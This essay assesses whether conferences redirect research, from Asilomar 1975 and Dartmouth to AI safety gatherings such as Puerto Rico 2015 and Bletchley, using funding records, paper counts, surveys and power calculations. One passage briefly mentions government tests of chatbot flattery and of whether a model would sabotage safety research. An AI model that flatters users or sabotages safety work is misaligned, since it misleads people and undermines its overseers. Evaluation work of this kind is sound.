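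Comparing meetings within one series is better than studying a single success, because the convention and many of the participants stay the same. But the comparison doesn't show that the format caused the failure in Copenhagen. The Kyoto Protocol set binding cuts only for industrialised countries, while a successor had to deal with the rapid growth of emissions elsewhere, so governments might have failed to agree however well the Danes had organised the meeting.

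The series also recovered, at least for a time, when the 2015 conference in Paris produced the Paris Agreement. *Globalising the Climate* describes Paris as another high-stakes meeting, meant to close a round of negotiations that had begun in 2007. High stakes and a deadline alone can't explain why Copenhagen failed.

### Asilomar, 1975

The Asilomar conference discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. The conference is probably the most famous example of scientists restraining their own research, but much of the restraint came before it.

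In June 1973, participants at a Gordon Research Conference on nucleic acids heard about the new technique and voted to send a letter of concern to the National Academy of Sciences. They also voted, by a much narrower majority, to make their concern public. The academy appointed a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg. In July 1974 the committee called on scientists to suspend certain experiments, proposed an international meeting, and asked the National Institutes of Health to set up an advisory committee, which the agency did that October.

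Before the Asilomar conference began, scientists had already stopped the experiments that worried them most, and the National Institutes of Health had a committee that could write rules.

Some 150 people gathered at the Californian conference centre on 24 February 1975. According to Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025), they were mostly American scientists, with representatives of companies and government agencies and 16 journalists. Over three and a half days, they worked out a position that most of the research should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that a few kinds of experiment should wait. The agency's committee first met the day after the conference ended, and the agency issued its guidelines in June 1976.

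Fear of outside control may have helped the scientists agree. Katja Grace's case study of the conference considers the risks of legal liability and future legislation as part of its circumstances. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for harm from their experiments, and many accounts credit this session with focusing their attention. If those accounts are right, part of the conference's effect came from information that a letter could have conveyed, though probably with less force.

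The agency would probably have issued some kind of rules without Asilomar, since its committee already existed. The conference's influence on the rules' content is easier to trace. Participants discussed using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, as a second barrier in case the first failed. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who was there, then led a group that built such a strain, and the guidelines required weakened strains for some experiments. This is a good example of a meeting affecting research direction, because the discussion, the project and the strain are all documented.

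The effect of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the agenda of biology as a whole is much less certain. The conference ended a pause that the 1974 letter had started, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. Genetic engineering would surely have become a large field without the conference, because the technique was so useful.

The organisers also kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the programme, which narrowed the debate. But they decided this before the participants arrived, so a small committee could have set the same limits without holding a conference.

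### Dartmouth, 1956

People often describe the summer workshop at Dartmouth College as the birth of artificial intelligence. In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to study the subject there for two months. The foundation gave them a little over half the money they requested.

Research on thinking machines was under way before the Dartmouth workshop, and scientists had discussed related questions for years as part of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. McCarthy had been editing a book of papers on automata with Shannon, and he wanted a name that stated the goal more plainly. The grant application for the workshop already used the term "artificial intelligence", so the discussions there can't have produced it.

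The most impressive work presented also came from elsewhere. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a program for proving theorems in logic, which they had been developing with Cliff Shaw. They would very likely have finished and published it without the workshop.

Participants came and went over the summer and did not agree on a common programme. McCarthy later recalled that they had stuck to the ideas they brought with them and exchanged little. His account deserves some weight because he had more reason than most to praise the meeting.

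Several participants in the Dartmouth workshop went on to lead the field. McCarthy and Minsky started a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy later founded a laboratory at Stanford, and Newell and Simon built another centre in Pittsburgh. But the four applicants must have known one another before the workshop, and Newell and Simon were already partners. A historian would need evidence that a university or funder acted because of the workshop to credit it with these laboratories.

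The name "artificial intelligence" was slow to catch on. Newell and Simon preferred "complex information processing" for years after the Dartmouth workshop. The workshop may have helped "artificial intelligence" spread by giving it an early group of users. Counting the rival terms in papers and course titles would be a reasonable test.

The Dartmouth workshop is more famous than the symposium on the mechanisation of thought processes that the National Physical Laboratory held in Teddington, near London, in November 1958. McCarthy and Minsky both gave papers at Teddington, and the proceedings appeared in print. Judged by what people presented and published, Teddington has at least as good a claim to importance as Dartmouth, but it came second and its title didn't include the term "artificial intelligence".

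### Choosing cases that succeeded

Suppose 200 groups of scientists each hold a workshop to launch a new field, and ten of the fields thrive for reasons unrelated to the workshops. A historian who studies only those ten will find a founding workshop behind every one, but this isn't evidence that the workshops helped, because the other 190 fields had them too.

Few people write about fields that never formed, so conferences that failed to found one are easy to overlook. The Dagstuhl records partly correct for this because they cover seminars regardless of outcome. They include ten attempts to launch a new area, after which collaboration showed no lasting rise.

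Journalists and historians also get the story by interviewing successful founders, and a single dramatic meeting is easier to recount than ten years of letters, drafts and grant applications. Anniversaries add to a meeting's fame. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, recounts how 300 people from six continents spent four days at Asilomar in February 2025 discussing the future of biotechnology in light of the 1975 conference. Such an event shows that people still find the original meeting inspiring, but that meeting could still have changed little at the time.

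A harder problem is that growing fields hold conferences, which makes it difficult to tell whether a conference caused the growth that followed. Lampel and Meyer describe field-configuring events as both products and drivers of a field's development. A subject with enough researchers, money and interest to hold a conference may be about to grow quickly even without one. In that case, the conference only marks the change, but people remember it as the cause because it has a date and a photograph.

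### When a chain of decisions is enough

A history without a control group can still be useful. An investigator can establish why a bridge collapsed without comparing it with a hundred similar bridges, because a rusted bolt and an overloaded lorry leave different traces. Social scientists use an equivalent method called *process tracing*, which tests each step between a supposed cause and its effect against what other explanations would predict.

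The chain of evidence for a conference's influence has to start with a dated record of what the relevant people intended beforehand. A specific event at the meeting, such as a vote, an argument or an introduction, must then have changed those intentions. Somebody with money, jobs or authority must have acted on the change, and there should be evidence that they did so because of the meeting, not just that they attended it. A claim about agenda change also needs figures for the field as a whole.

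The three best-known cases differ a good deal in how much of this they can supply.

| Link in the chain | Cochlear implants | Asilomar | Dartmouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of earlier positions | Garud's notes from two conferences | The 1974 letter | The grant application |
| Decision at the meeting | Consensus on the type of device | Agreed statement on precautions | None |
| Action by someone with authority | Not clear | Federal guidelines in 1976 | No clear link |
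| Would it have happened anyway? | Quite possibly | Rules probably, their details perhaps not | The name already existed |

The last row is the hardest to fill in. Even if a complete chain shows that a meeting led to a change, the change might have happened without it. The political scientists whose 2012 conference was cancelled seem to have found other co-authors, and a funder who missed a workshop might have read the same argument in a report six months later.

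The case that a meeting changed the course of events is stronger if the organisers expected a different result, if no other group was planning to do the same thing, or if the decision was close. The 1973 vote at the Gordon conference was close. Had a few more people voted against publicity, the scientists' concern might have stayed within the academy for some time, and the public call for a pause might have come later or not at all. On this evidence, the case is stronger for that vote than for anything that happened at Asilomar.

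## AI safety gatherings: the claims and the records behind them

AI safety organisations often publish the reasons for their decisions, including whom they fund, soon after making them, so we can check some claims about their meetings against dated records. People make large claims for four gatherings in particular: a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015, its sequel at Asilomar in 2017, the government summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and a meeting on research priorities in Singapore in 2025.

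### Puerto Rico, 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The programme in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on economics, law, how soon human-level AI might arrive, and whether such a system could rapidly improve itself. The organisers excluded the press and left more than two hours each afternoon for discussion on the beach. Participants included the founders of the AI company DeepMind, Elon Musk, the author of a leading textbook, and many of the few people then studying long-term AI risks.

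Conn (2015), writing for the institute in *2015: An Amazing Year in Review*, puts attendance at about 80. She writes that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, but that by the end "essentially everyone" had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a small group working on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Its director, Nate Soares, went further in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015). He called the conference the turning point and expected that some people would one day see it as the "birthplace of the field".

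Soares knew the subject well, but he had an interest in the answer. MIRI had received $300,000 from the grants programme that followed the conference, and he was writing the day before a fundraising drive. His best evidence is that he had expected to spend the conference answering objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were dangerous, but found that people quickly agreed there were serious problems to work on.

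That could mean the conference changed their minds, or that they had changed them earlier without Soares noticing. Two members of the organising committee, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, had already chaired a panel on AI's long-term future for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also include people such as Stuart Armstrong, who was already studying the risks of AI at Oxford.

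Interest in the subject had been growing for months. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines much more capable than people. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records growing mainstream attention that year, including from Musk and Stephen Hawking, and the launch of two organisations.

Some of the supposed consequences have other explanations. Soares cites AAAI's first workshop on safety and ethics as a sign that the field was taking notice. But Conn places the AAAI conference in January 2015 too, so the organisers must have planned the workshop before the Puerto Rico meeting. Soares also mentions planned safety sessions at two other conferences, including NIPS, a large machine learning meeting. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reports that NIPS attendance almost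 doubled that year, to nearly 4,000. A field growing this fast would probably have held more sessions on many subjects, including safety.

### What the meeting added to the book

The best evidence of what the conference itself changed comes from a funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was then choosing which causes to support and had begun to investigate risks from AI. It wanted to know what mainstream computer scientists thought of arguments like Bostrom's. When its staff heard about the conference, they paused the investigation and sent two people. While they waited for it, they did little on the subject except keep up with major new publications, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

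Afterwards they called the conference "a major update". The open letter had convinced them that a wide variety of experts saw real risks and thought useful research could begin. They also pointed to Musk's promise of $10 million, and by March 2015 they had made AI risk one of their priorities.

This sequence makes it unusually easy to distinguish the book's influence from the conference's. The funder was already investigating Bostrom's arguments, among other things, and the conference then persuaded its staff that experts took such arguments seriously. Without the conference, the staff would presumably have continued the investigation and interviewed some of the same people, perhaps reaching the same conclusion a few months later.

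The change was also modest at first. Biosecurity remained the funder's top priority among global risks, and its staff weren't sure how much would be left for them to fund after Musk's donation.

### What the grants added to the meeting

Musk announced his donation at the end of the conference, according to Conn. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) published the news on 15 January and noted that the donation followed his participation. Soares says Musk was impressed by how quickly AI researchers were turning to the problem.

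That is another person's account of Musk's motives. He was already an adviser to CSER and had spoken publicly about the danger of AI, so he may have been ready to give money before the meeting. A letter or email from late 2014 could settle whether he was. The meeting more plausibly affected where the money went, since it provided an organisation to distribute the funds and a document setting out research priorities.

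FLI received nearly 300 applications. It chose 37 teams to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this because its staff thought strong proposals would otherwise go unfunded (GiveWell, 2015, *Future of Life Institute grant*).

Soares estimated that fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment in mid-2014. Comparing that figure with the 300 applications may overstate the change, because the programme also covered economics, law and autonomous weapons, and researchers can describe their existing work in whatever terms a funder prefers. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the grants a year and a half after the projects began, its staff had become more worried about proposals that nominally addressed safety but continued work the researchers would have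 done anyway.

The reviewers also tried to judge which projects depended on the money. Nine seemed promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme, and another four seemed particularly likely to help the field grow. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, who would probably have pursued something similar anyway. Some of the six policy projects might also have happened in a similar form without the money. The reviewers had little confidence in these judgements because they hadn't studied the projects in depth.

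FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or joined. Both are totals, so they include work that would have happened anyway. Any papers the programme did add are better evidence for the effect of grants than for the effect of the three-day meeting in Puerto Rico.

The programme probably did little to steer researchers towards the systems that most of the field now studies. According to GiveWell's page, deep learning, the technique behind today's large models, was somewhat under-represented among the funded projects. Pressure to keep budgets small may have led some strong applicants to withdraw.

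The open letter had at least one documented effect. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted the computer scientist Stuart Russell partly because of it, and Russell then argued for including similar language in a call for proposals. The letter might have attracted fewer prominent signatories if the organisers had relied on email instead of a conference, though people can sign a letter without attending one.

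### Asilomar, 2017

FLI held a sequel in January 2017 at Asilomar, the Californian centre where biologists had met in 1975. Open Philanthropy, on its 2016 grant page, expected it to cost $150,000 or more. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, reports 150 participants, including Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *BAI 2017*, the first two days of the five-day event were a workshop for people who had already won the institute's grants. Some attendees therefore had money to work on AI safety before they arrived, so their later papers are weak evidence that the conference influenced them.

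The main product of the 2017 Asilomar conference was a list of 23 principles for developing AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) describes them as "broadly recognized as formative to many subsequent AI ethics and governance efforts". CSER (2017) also called the principles a major outcome. The organisers wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that they had found the event "extraordinarily inspiring", which is evidence of the mood but not of what anyone did next.

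Much of the drafting took place before the conference. The Future of Life Institute says that the organisers reviewed existing reports, reduced the views they found to a set of principles, surveyed attendees extensively, and revised the list. Small groups then discussed it at Asilomar. Comparing the list those groups received with the final version would show what the discussions changed.

Testing whether the principles were formative would be harder. Later committees may have used similar language because they had read the principles, or because most people who write about AI ethics endorse safety, privacy and human control. The same distinctive wording or a citation would be better evidence than a similar list of values.

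Funding figures could easily make this conference look more influential than it was. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a database of events, grants and publications in the field, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety at $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, of which $30 million was a single grant to OpenAI in March. The grant came two months after Asilomar, but no published record seems to connect the two. Open Philanthropy had also begun to spend more in 2016, when it committed $5.6 million to a new centre that Russell led at Berkeley.

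### Bletchley Park, 2023

The Bletchley summit in November 2023 was mainly a meeting of governments and AI companies. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* says that Britain and the United States led it and that China and a few other countries attended. Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, recall that world leaders there recognised AI's "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Both were senior officials at the AI Safety Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI systems.

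The Bletchley summit led to further government action. At a follow-up meeting in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous risks, and 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop common thresholds. In Lampel and Meyer's terms, Bletchley had a strong mandate because its attendees could commit governments and companies to act.

But the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Safety Institute, existed before the summit. *On the UK Summit*, a detailed account from the time, reproduces an update from the taskforce and shows that several large companies had agreed in June 2023 to give the taskforce early access to their models. Britain would therefore probably have had a public body testing AI systems without the summit, though perhaps under another name and with less standing abroad.

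Other countries set up similar institutes, which is better evidence of the summit's influence. But governments were also reacting to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, so some would probably have acted anyway. Minutes or budget requests could show whether officials in Canada or Australia were planning an institute before November 2023.

Government action affected research more slowly. Britain's AI Security Institute, which took that name in February 2025, reported in 2024 that it had more than 30 technical researchers. Its research directors included Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, both already established in AI research. When such people move to a government laboratory, some of their work there replaces what they would have done elsewhere. But access to companies' unreleased models may let them do research they could not do at a university.

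By spring 2026 the AI Security Institute was regularly describing new work on its blog, including tests of GPT-5.5's ability to carry out cyberattacks, a study of how the phrasing of questions affects flattery by chatbots, and methods for checking whether a model would sabotage safety research. This is a change in who does AI safety research and what they can study. Most of the credit belongs to a continuing organisation with a budget, and the summit deserves credit only for what the taskforce would not have achieved without it.

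Bletchley's clearest link to the research agenda is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science commissioned by countries at the summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the review, and the Singapore meeting drew on it.

### Singapore, 2025

The closest thing to a direct claim about research direction comes from the Singapore meeting. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2025), more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met on 26 April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical research. The meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), which has 88 authors. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by the meeting's Singaporean hosts, says that the experts came from 11 countries and calls the document "a significant international milestone".

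The Singapore Conference on AI (2025) said the field needed research areas that people broadly agree are valuable. Getting so many people to agree on a list of these areas is an achievement, but it doesn't show that any of those people changed what they worked on. Experts are most likely to agree on areas that many of them already study, so if papers on those subjects increase, the list may only have described a trend that had already begun.

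The document could still influence people who did not attend, such as a grant officer who uses it to write a call for proposals. A call that quoted the document, or funded an area that had received little money before, would be good evidence of this influence. The organisers describe it as a living document, so changes between versions could also show whether they are leading researchers or following them.

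The effects of this meeting would be hard to separate from those of two others that week, because researchers who attended all three may not know at which one they first heard an idea. The research organisation FAR.AI held a workshop in Singapore on 23 April with more than 40 presentations, according to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference, began there the next day.

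No gathering in 2026 seems to have a better-documented claim. FAR.AI's London workshop in March attracted more than 200 people, but it is too recent for its effects on research to be visible. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* describes the workshop's themes but doesn't identify any decisions that followed.

### Papers, authors and money

If a meeting redirected the field, the number of papers or the amount of funding might change abruptly soon afterwards. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts papers on arXiv, the main online archive for AI research, that match a set of safety terms. It also gives separate counts for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training models using people's judgements of their answers, and for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a neural network.

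| Year | AI safety papers | Change on previous year | RLHF and related methods | Mechanistic interpretability | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | – | 25 | 69 | – |
| 2022 | 427 | +22% | 43 | 81 | – |
| 2023 | 890 | +108% | 275 | 125 | Bletchley (November) |
| 2024 | 2,191 | +146% | 1,010 | 257 | Seoul (May) |
| 2025 | 3,813 | +74% | 1,777 | 657 | Paris (February), Singapore (April) |

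The number of safety papers doubled in 2023, but the Bletchley summit came too late in the year to explain much of the increase. ChatGPT is a far more likely cause. It had just shown how well RLHF worked, and papers on RLHF increased more than sixfold that year.

Growth was even faster in 2024, which would fit a delayed effect of Bletchley or ChatGPT equally well. Many researchers who became interested because of ChatGPT in early 2023 would not have finished a paper until the following year. Monthly figures might help, but the two events are too close together for the series alone to separate their effects.

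The number of interpretability papers grew fastest in 2025, by 156 per cent. None of the summits was mainly about interpretability. DeepMind had released a large set of free interpretability tools in July 2024, and that release seems at least as plausible an explanation for the growth as any meeting.

These counts are also an imperfect measure of agenda change. AI research as a whole was growing, and authors may have started using safety terms for work they already did. RLHF is now a standard way to train commercial models, so many papers about it have little to do with safety. Safety's share of all papers is a better measure, and it has also risen. At the three leading machine learning conferences, it went from well under 1 per cent of accepted papers in 2019 to about 8 per cent in 2026. The field's agenda has changed, but these figures don't show that meetings caused the change.

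The yearly counts start too late to test the claims about Puerto Rico or Asilomar. The database lists events from earlier years, and these become much more frequent between 2015 and 2017. But its compiler chose which events to record and treats Puerto Rico as a turning point, citing Soares, so using the timeline to confirm Soares's claim would be circular.

Funding changed more clearly in 2023, when governments began to contribute on a large scale. Before then, philanthropists gave nearly all the money in the database, which lists about $764 million in individual grants up to mid-2026. Britain's institute and taskforce account for about $159 million, and Canada's institute for $36.5 million.

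This change coincides with Bletchley, but part of the British money went to a taskforce that predated the summit. Grants for AI governance had also been rising quickly before the summit, from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023. The larger proportional increase came in 2022, the year before the summit.

Researchers have begun to map who works with whom in the field, but not to test the effect of meetings. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studies co-authorship within and between AI safety and AI ethics. Its network leaves out everyone with a single paper, so it contains only 4,564 authors, 22 per cent of those in the data. This makes sense for studying established communities, but it would be a serious omission in a study of conferences, because somebody who attends a workshop and then writes a first paper on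 safety would be missing.

### What organisers ask attendees

Most organisers rely on surveys to find out what their events achieve. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Effective Altruism Global conferences and supports smaller ones called EAGx. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and reducing risks from AI is one of its main causes.

The centre surveys attendees after each EAGx conference and again six months later. It asks how many new connections they made, what they found most valuable and what they plan to do as a result. Fodor and Tidmarsh, who helped organise the 2023 Australian conference, report that the centre treats connections per dollar as a key measure of success.

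Fodor and Tidmarsh were not satisfied with this, because people who enjoyed a conference may want to believe it was useful, and plans made in the excitement of the weekend may come to nothing. They surveyed attendees before the conference and six months after it, without asking what they thought the event had done for them. They also gave the same questions to people from the movement's Australian mailing list and social media groups who had not attended.

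In the 21-question survey, people reported how many of the movement's events they had attended in the past six months, how many people in it they knew well enough to ask a favour, how much they had donated, and when they had last applied for a grant or a job. They also rated how much priority the movement should give to AI risk and other causes. Around 42 per cent of each group dropped out before the second survey. That left 78 people in total, and the attendees among them were only about 15 per cent of everyone at the conference.

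Fodor and Tidmarsh found no reliable difference between the groups in how 19 of the 20 numerical answers changed. The exception was donations, which fell among people who stayed away. They reasonably dismiss this result, because some people donate once a year, near the end of Australia's tax year in June, and the second survey asked only about the months since then.

From the start, attendees had an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 among non-attendees, and had been to nearly twice as many events. Fodor and Tidmarsh argue that finding these differences shows the survey could have detected an effect of the conference. I don't think it does. A gap that large is easy to detect with 78 people, but a worthwhile effect of a conference could be much smaller.

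A commenter on *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* estimated that a study of its size would have only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the survey's scales. A difference that large could mean that a fifth of attendees had moved up one step, for instance from reading about effective altruism monthly to reading about it weekly. Detecting it reliably would take about 200 people in each group.

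The survey therefore rules out a large change in the typical attendee's habits and opinions, but not a modest one. It is even less informative about rare, large effects. If one attendee in ten made a major career change because of the conference, the sample would include only about four such people.

The centre's events team replied in the same discussion that they aim for concrete changes of plan, such as a new job or collaborator. They added that a handful of people often account for much of an event's value. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but if it is right, the average number of connections is a poor measure of whether an event succeeded.

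### Connections and career changes

A count of new connections shows that people met. Organisers can use it to compare formats, as long as they ask the same question each time and similar people reply. In a small community with several events a year, people are likely to meet anyway, and the count doesn't show how many would have. It also doesn't show whether the meetings had any later effect. At Harvard, sharing a room led to more joint grant applications, but Lane and colleagues could not detect any increase in joint papers.

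The Australian survey is another reason for caution. Its question about favours gives something close to a count of lasting connections, and over six months that number did not grow reliably more among attendees than among others. The answers are rough, though. One person reported 200 such friends in the first survey and 100 in the second.

A self-reported career change is more informative, especially if it includes a date and a job that others can check. One attendee wrote in the same discussion that their first EAGx conference had dramatically changed their career, and that they would quite probably have ended up in unrelated work without it. People often know what prompted them to apply for a job, so an account like this is good evidence that a conference can change someone's career.

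Attendees' accounts of how a conference changed their lives are not good evidence of how often such changes happen. People whose lives changed are more likely to answer a follow-up survey and to post about their experience. One of the study's organisers pointed out that people attending for the first time are often becoming much more involved anyway. Someone who was already going to change career that year may remember the conference as the moment they decided.

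FAR.AI's alignment workshops are more directly about AI safety research, but there is less evidence about their results. The organisation publishes programmes, recordings and favourable comments from well-known researchers. It doesn't seem to have published a follow-up survey with response rates, let alone one that includes people who did not attend.

Selection is likely to be strong at these workshops. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a newcomer's account of that year's London event, reports that the bar to attend was higher than expected. Even this newcomer had already entered the field through a fellowship in Cambridge. FAR.AI could learn a good deal by asking both attendees and the people it turned away what they are working on, instead of whether the workshop was valuable.

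### When a few people are most of the field

The best argument for these gatherings is that the field was so small. If fewer than five people worked full-time on alignment in 2014, a conference that brought in five more would have more than doubled their number. A study of citations or co-authorship would have had almost nothing to measure, and a survey of 80 attendees could easily have missed the change.

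Funding can also spread a conference's effect far beyond its attendees. Open Philanthropy's recorded spending on technical AI safety in 2015 was $1.19 million, almost exactly the size of its grant to the programme that followed the Puerto Rico conference. In Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, staff say that after putting significant time into that grant, they came to believe the cause might justify a full-time employee. They began a trial with Daniel Dewey, who had attended the conference and helped to run the grants programme, and he later took charge of their work on AI risk.

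By the end of 2024 the same funder had spent roughly $300 million on AI safety. The weekend conference in Puerto Rico shouldn't be credited with all of that spending, since the funder's staff were investigating the subject before they heard about the conference. But if attending made them commit sooner or with more confidence, that influence could matter more than everything the other attendees published as a result, and a comparison of attendees with non-attendees would miss it.

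This argument weakens as a field grows. By the time of the Singapore meeting in 2025, thousands of people were publishing on AI safety and several governments were funding it. A hundred experts were a small part of the field, and a funder could learn what researchers thought without going to a conference.

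## How to test a claim about one gathering

To test a claim that a workshop redirected research on some problem, we need to know what changed, by how much and by when. For a workshop of 80 people, about the size of the Puerto Rico conference, a testable claim would be that ten attendees who would otherwise have worked on something else were working mainly on the problem two years later.

The next step is to list other possible causes of the change and estimate how much of it would have happened anyway, preferably before seeing any results. Anyone who checks 20 outcomes at the usual 5 per cent significance level should expect about one to look like an effect even if the workshop had no effect, and may then be tempted to decide that this outcome was the workshop's purpose.

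Finally, the evaluator needs a record that would look different if the workshop had had no effect. The table lists a possible record for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Likely rival cause | Record that would differ |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees found new collaborators | They would have found these partners, or others, anyway | Each person's total co-authors, compared with those of similar people who stayed away |
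| An idea spread | The paper was already attracting readers online | Citations by people who heard the talk and by people who missed it because of a clash |
| People changed topic | They already planned to, or the topic was growing everywhere | Project plans from before the workshop, for attendees and non-attendees |
| The field's agenda changed | New money, or a striking result elsewhere | Dated reasons for funding and hiring decisions |

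### What to expect from 80 people

Eighty people form 80 × 79/2 = 3,160 pairs. Campos and colleagues estimated that cancelling the political science meeting prevented 76 collaborations among about 8.83 million pairs. At that rate, the workshop would produce about 0.03 extra collaborations, or one for every 37 workshops of its size.

In the Harvard experiment, Boudreau and colleagues found that sharing a room raised a pair's chance of applying for a grant together by 0.12 percentage points. Across 3,160 pairs, that comes to 3.8 extra joint applications, about 140 times the previous estimate.

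Nearly all of this gap comes from group size, and the effects per person are almost the same. Pair rates are lower at a large meeting because each person has more possible partners. A political scientist at the annual meeting had about 4,200, while a scientist in a Harvard room had about 33.

| | Political science meeting | Harvard rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Extra collaborations per 100,000 pairs | 0.86 | 120 |
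| Expected from 80 people, scaled by pairs | 0.03 | 3.8 |
| Extra collaborators per person | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| Expected from 80 people, scaled by person | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The close match in the last two rows is partly luck, because both estimates are imprecise and they measure different things. The political scientists' collaborations were papers that appeared one to four years later. Harvard's were applications, sent within weeks, for funding that required at least two investigators. Many of those applications may not have led to a paper, and the follow-up in *Engineering serendipity* showed no detectable increase in joint papers.

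The two studies also make different comparisons. The political scientists lost a whole meeting, but most could go to another within a year. The Harvard scientists all attended the same kind of event, and the experiment changed only which of their colleagues they met. They also worked for one university and its hospitals, so meeting again was easy. An 80-person workshop on a specialised problem doesn't closely resemble either case. A reasonable guess is that it would produce between zero and a handful of extra joint projects. An organiser who reports 20 should show how many involve people who were already working together.

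### How many people a test needs

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80 per cent, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. To compare two equal groups, they need roughly this many people in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups with the outcome. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For the fall in collaboration after the cancelled meeting, from 15.6 to 13.2 per cent, n is about 3,400 people per group, so an evaluator would need to combine more than 40 workshops of 80 people and compare the attendees with an equal number of non-attendees in total.

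Even with 36,956 records, Campos and colleagues had barely enough data. With a standard error of 0.88 points, they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of about 2.5 points, which is slightly larger than the one they found.

A study comparing 80 attendees of one workshop with 80 similar non-attendees would detect an effect of 2.4 points only about 7 per cent of the time, which is barely above the rate of false alarms. Even if the two groups had exactly equal results, the plausible range for the effect would run from −11 to +11 points. A null result from one workshop would therefore be very weak evidence against an effect of ordinary size.

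It can say more about a grand claim, because large effects need far fewer people.

| Rate without the meeting | Rate with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 13.2% | 15.6% | 3,400 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 40% | 30 |

If an organiser says a workshop changed what most attendees work on, 80 attendees and a good comparison group are enough to test the claim.

Counting joint projects without a comparison group is worse. If the Harvard rates applied in full to our 80 people, they would submit about five joint applications without the workshop and about nine with it. But a group that averages five will reach nine or more by chance about 7 per cent of the time, and in practice nobody knows that the baseline is five.

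### If a few meetings matter most

Evidence about the average workshop can't refute a claim that one famous meeting was an exception. Most workshops may do nothing, while one in a hundred gives a field its main problem for the next decade. In that case, a study of 50 workshops chosen at random has a 60 per cent chance of including none of the exceptions.

The same problem arises within a single meeting if it changes only a few careers. Fodor and Tidmarsh accept this about the effective altruism conference they surveyed, but add that it shouldn't distract from the lack of evidence that the conference affected most attendees.

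If important meetings are rare, any one meeting is probably not important, so anyone who calls it important needs evidence about that meeting. Some kinds of evidence are much better than others. If ten of 1,000 workshops redirected a field, prominent attendees might call nine of those ten a turning point. They might also say this about 99 of the other 990, because people enjoy workshops and like to have been present at the start of something. Their praise would then be right in nine of 108 cases, or about 8 per cent.

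Now suppose a funder changes its plans after a workshop and records at the time that something it learned there was the reason. If this happens after five of the ten important workshops and five of the others, half of the workshops with such a record are important. These numbers are invented, but they show why one dated memo can be stronger evidence than a page of testimonials. A good test of a meeting's influence relies on evidence that would rarely exist if the meeting had not mattered.

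The argument from rare successes is also weaker as a reason to hold more workshops. To make that case, one would need to know how often the successes happen and how large they are, which means counting the workshops that led nowhere. One would also have to count any that sent a field in a bad direction.

### Drawing lots for places

A lottery is the most trustworthy way to test the effect of attending, because only chance decides who gets in. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest taking about 60 borderline applicants, admitting half at random, and paying both halves to answer a survey six months later. With 30 people in each group, one conference could detect only a very large effect. Ten conferences that pooled their results would have 300 in each group, enough to detect a rise in an outcome from 10 to 18 per cent.

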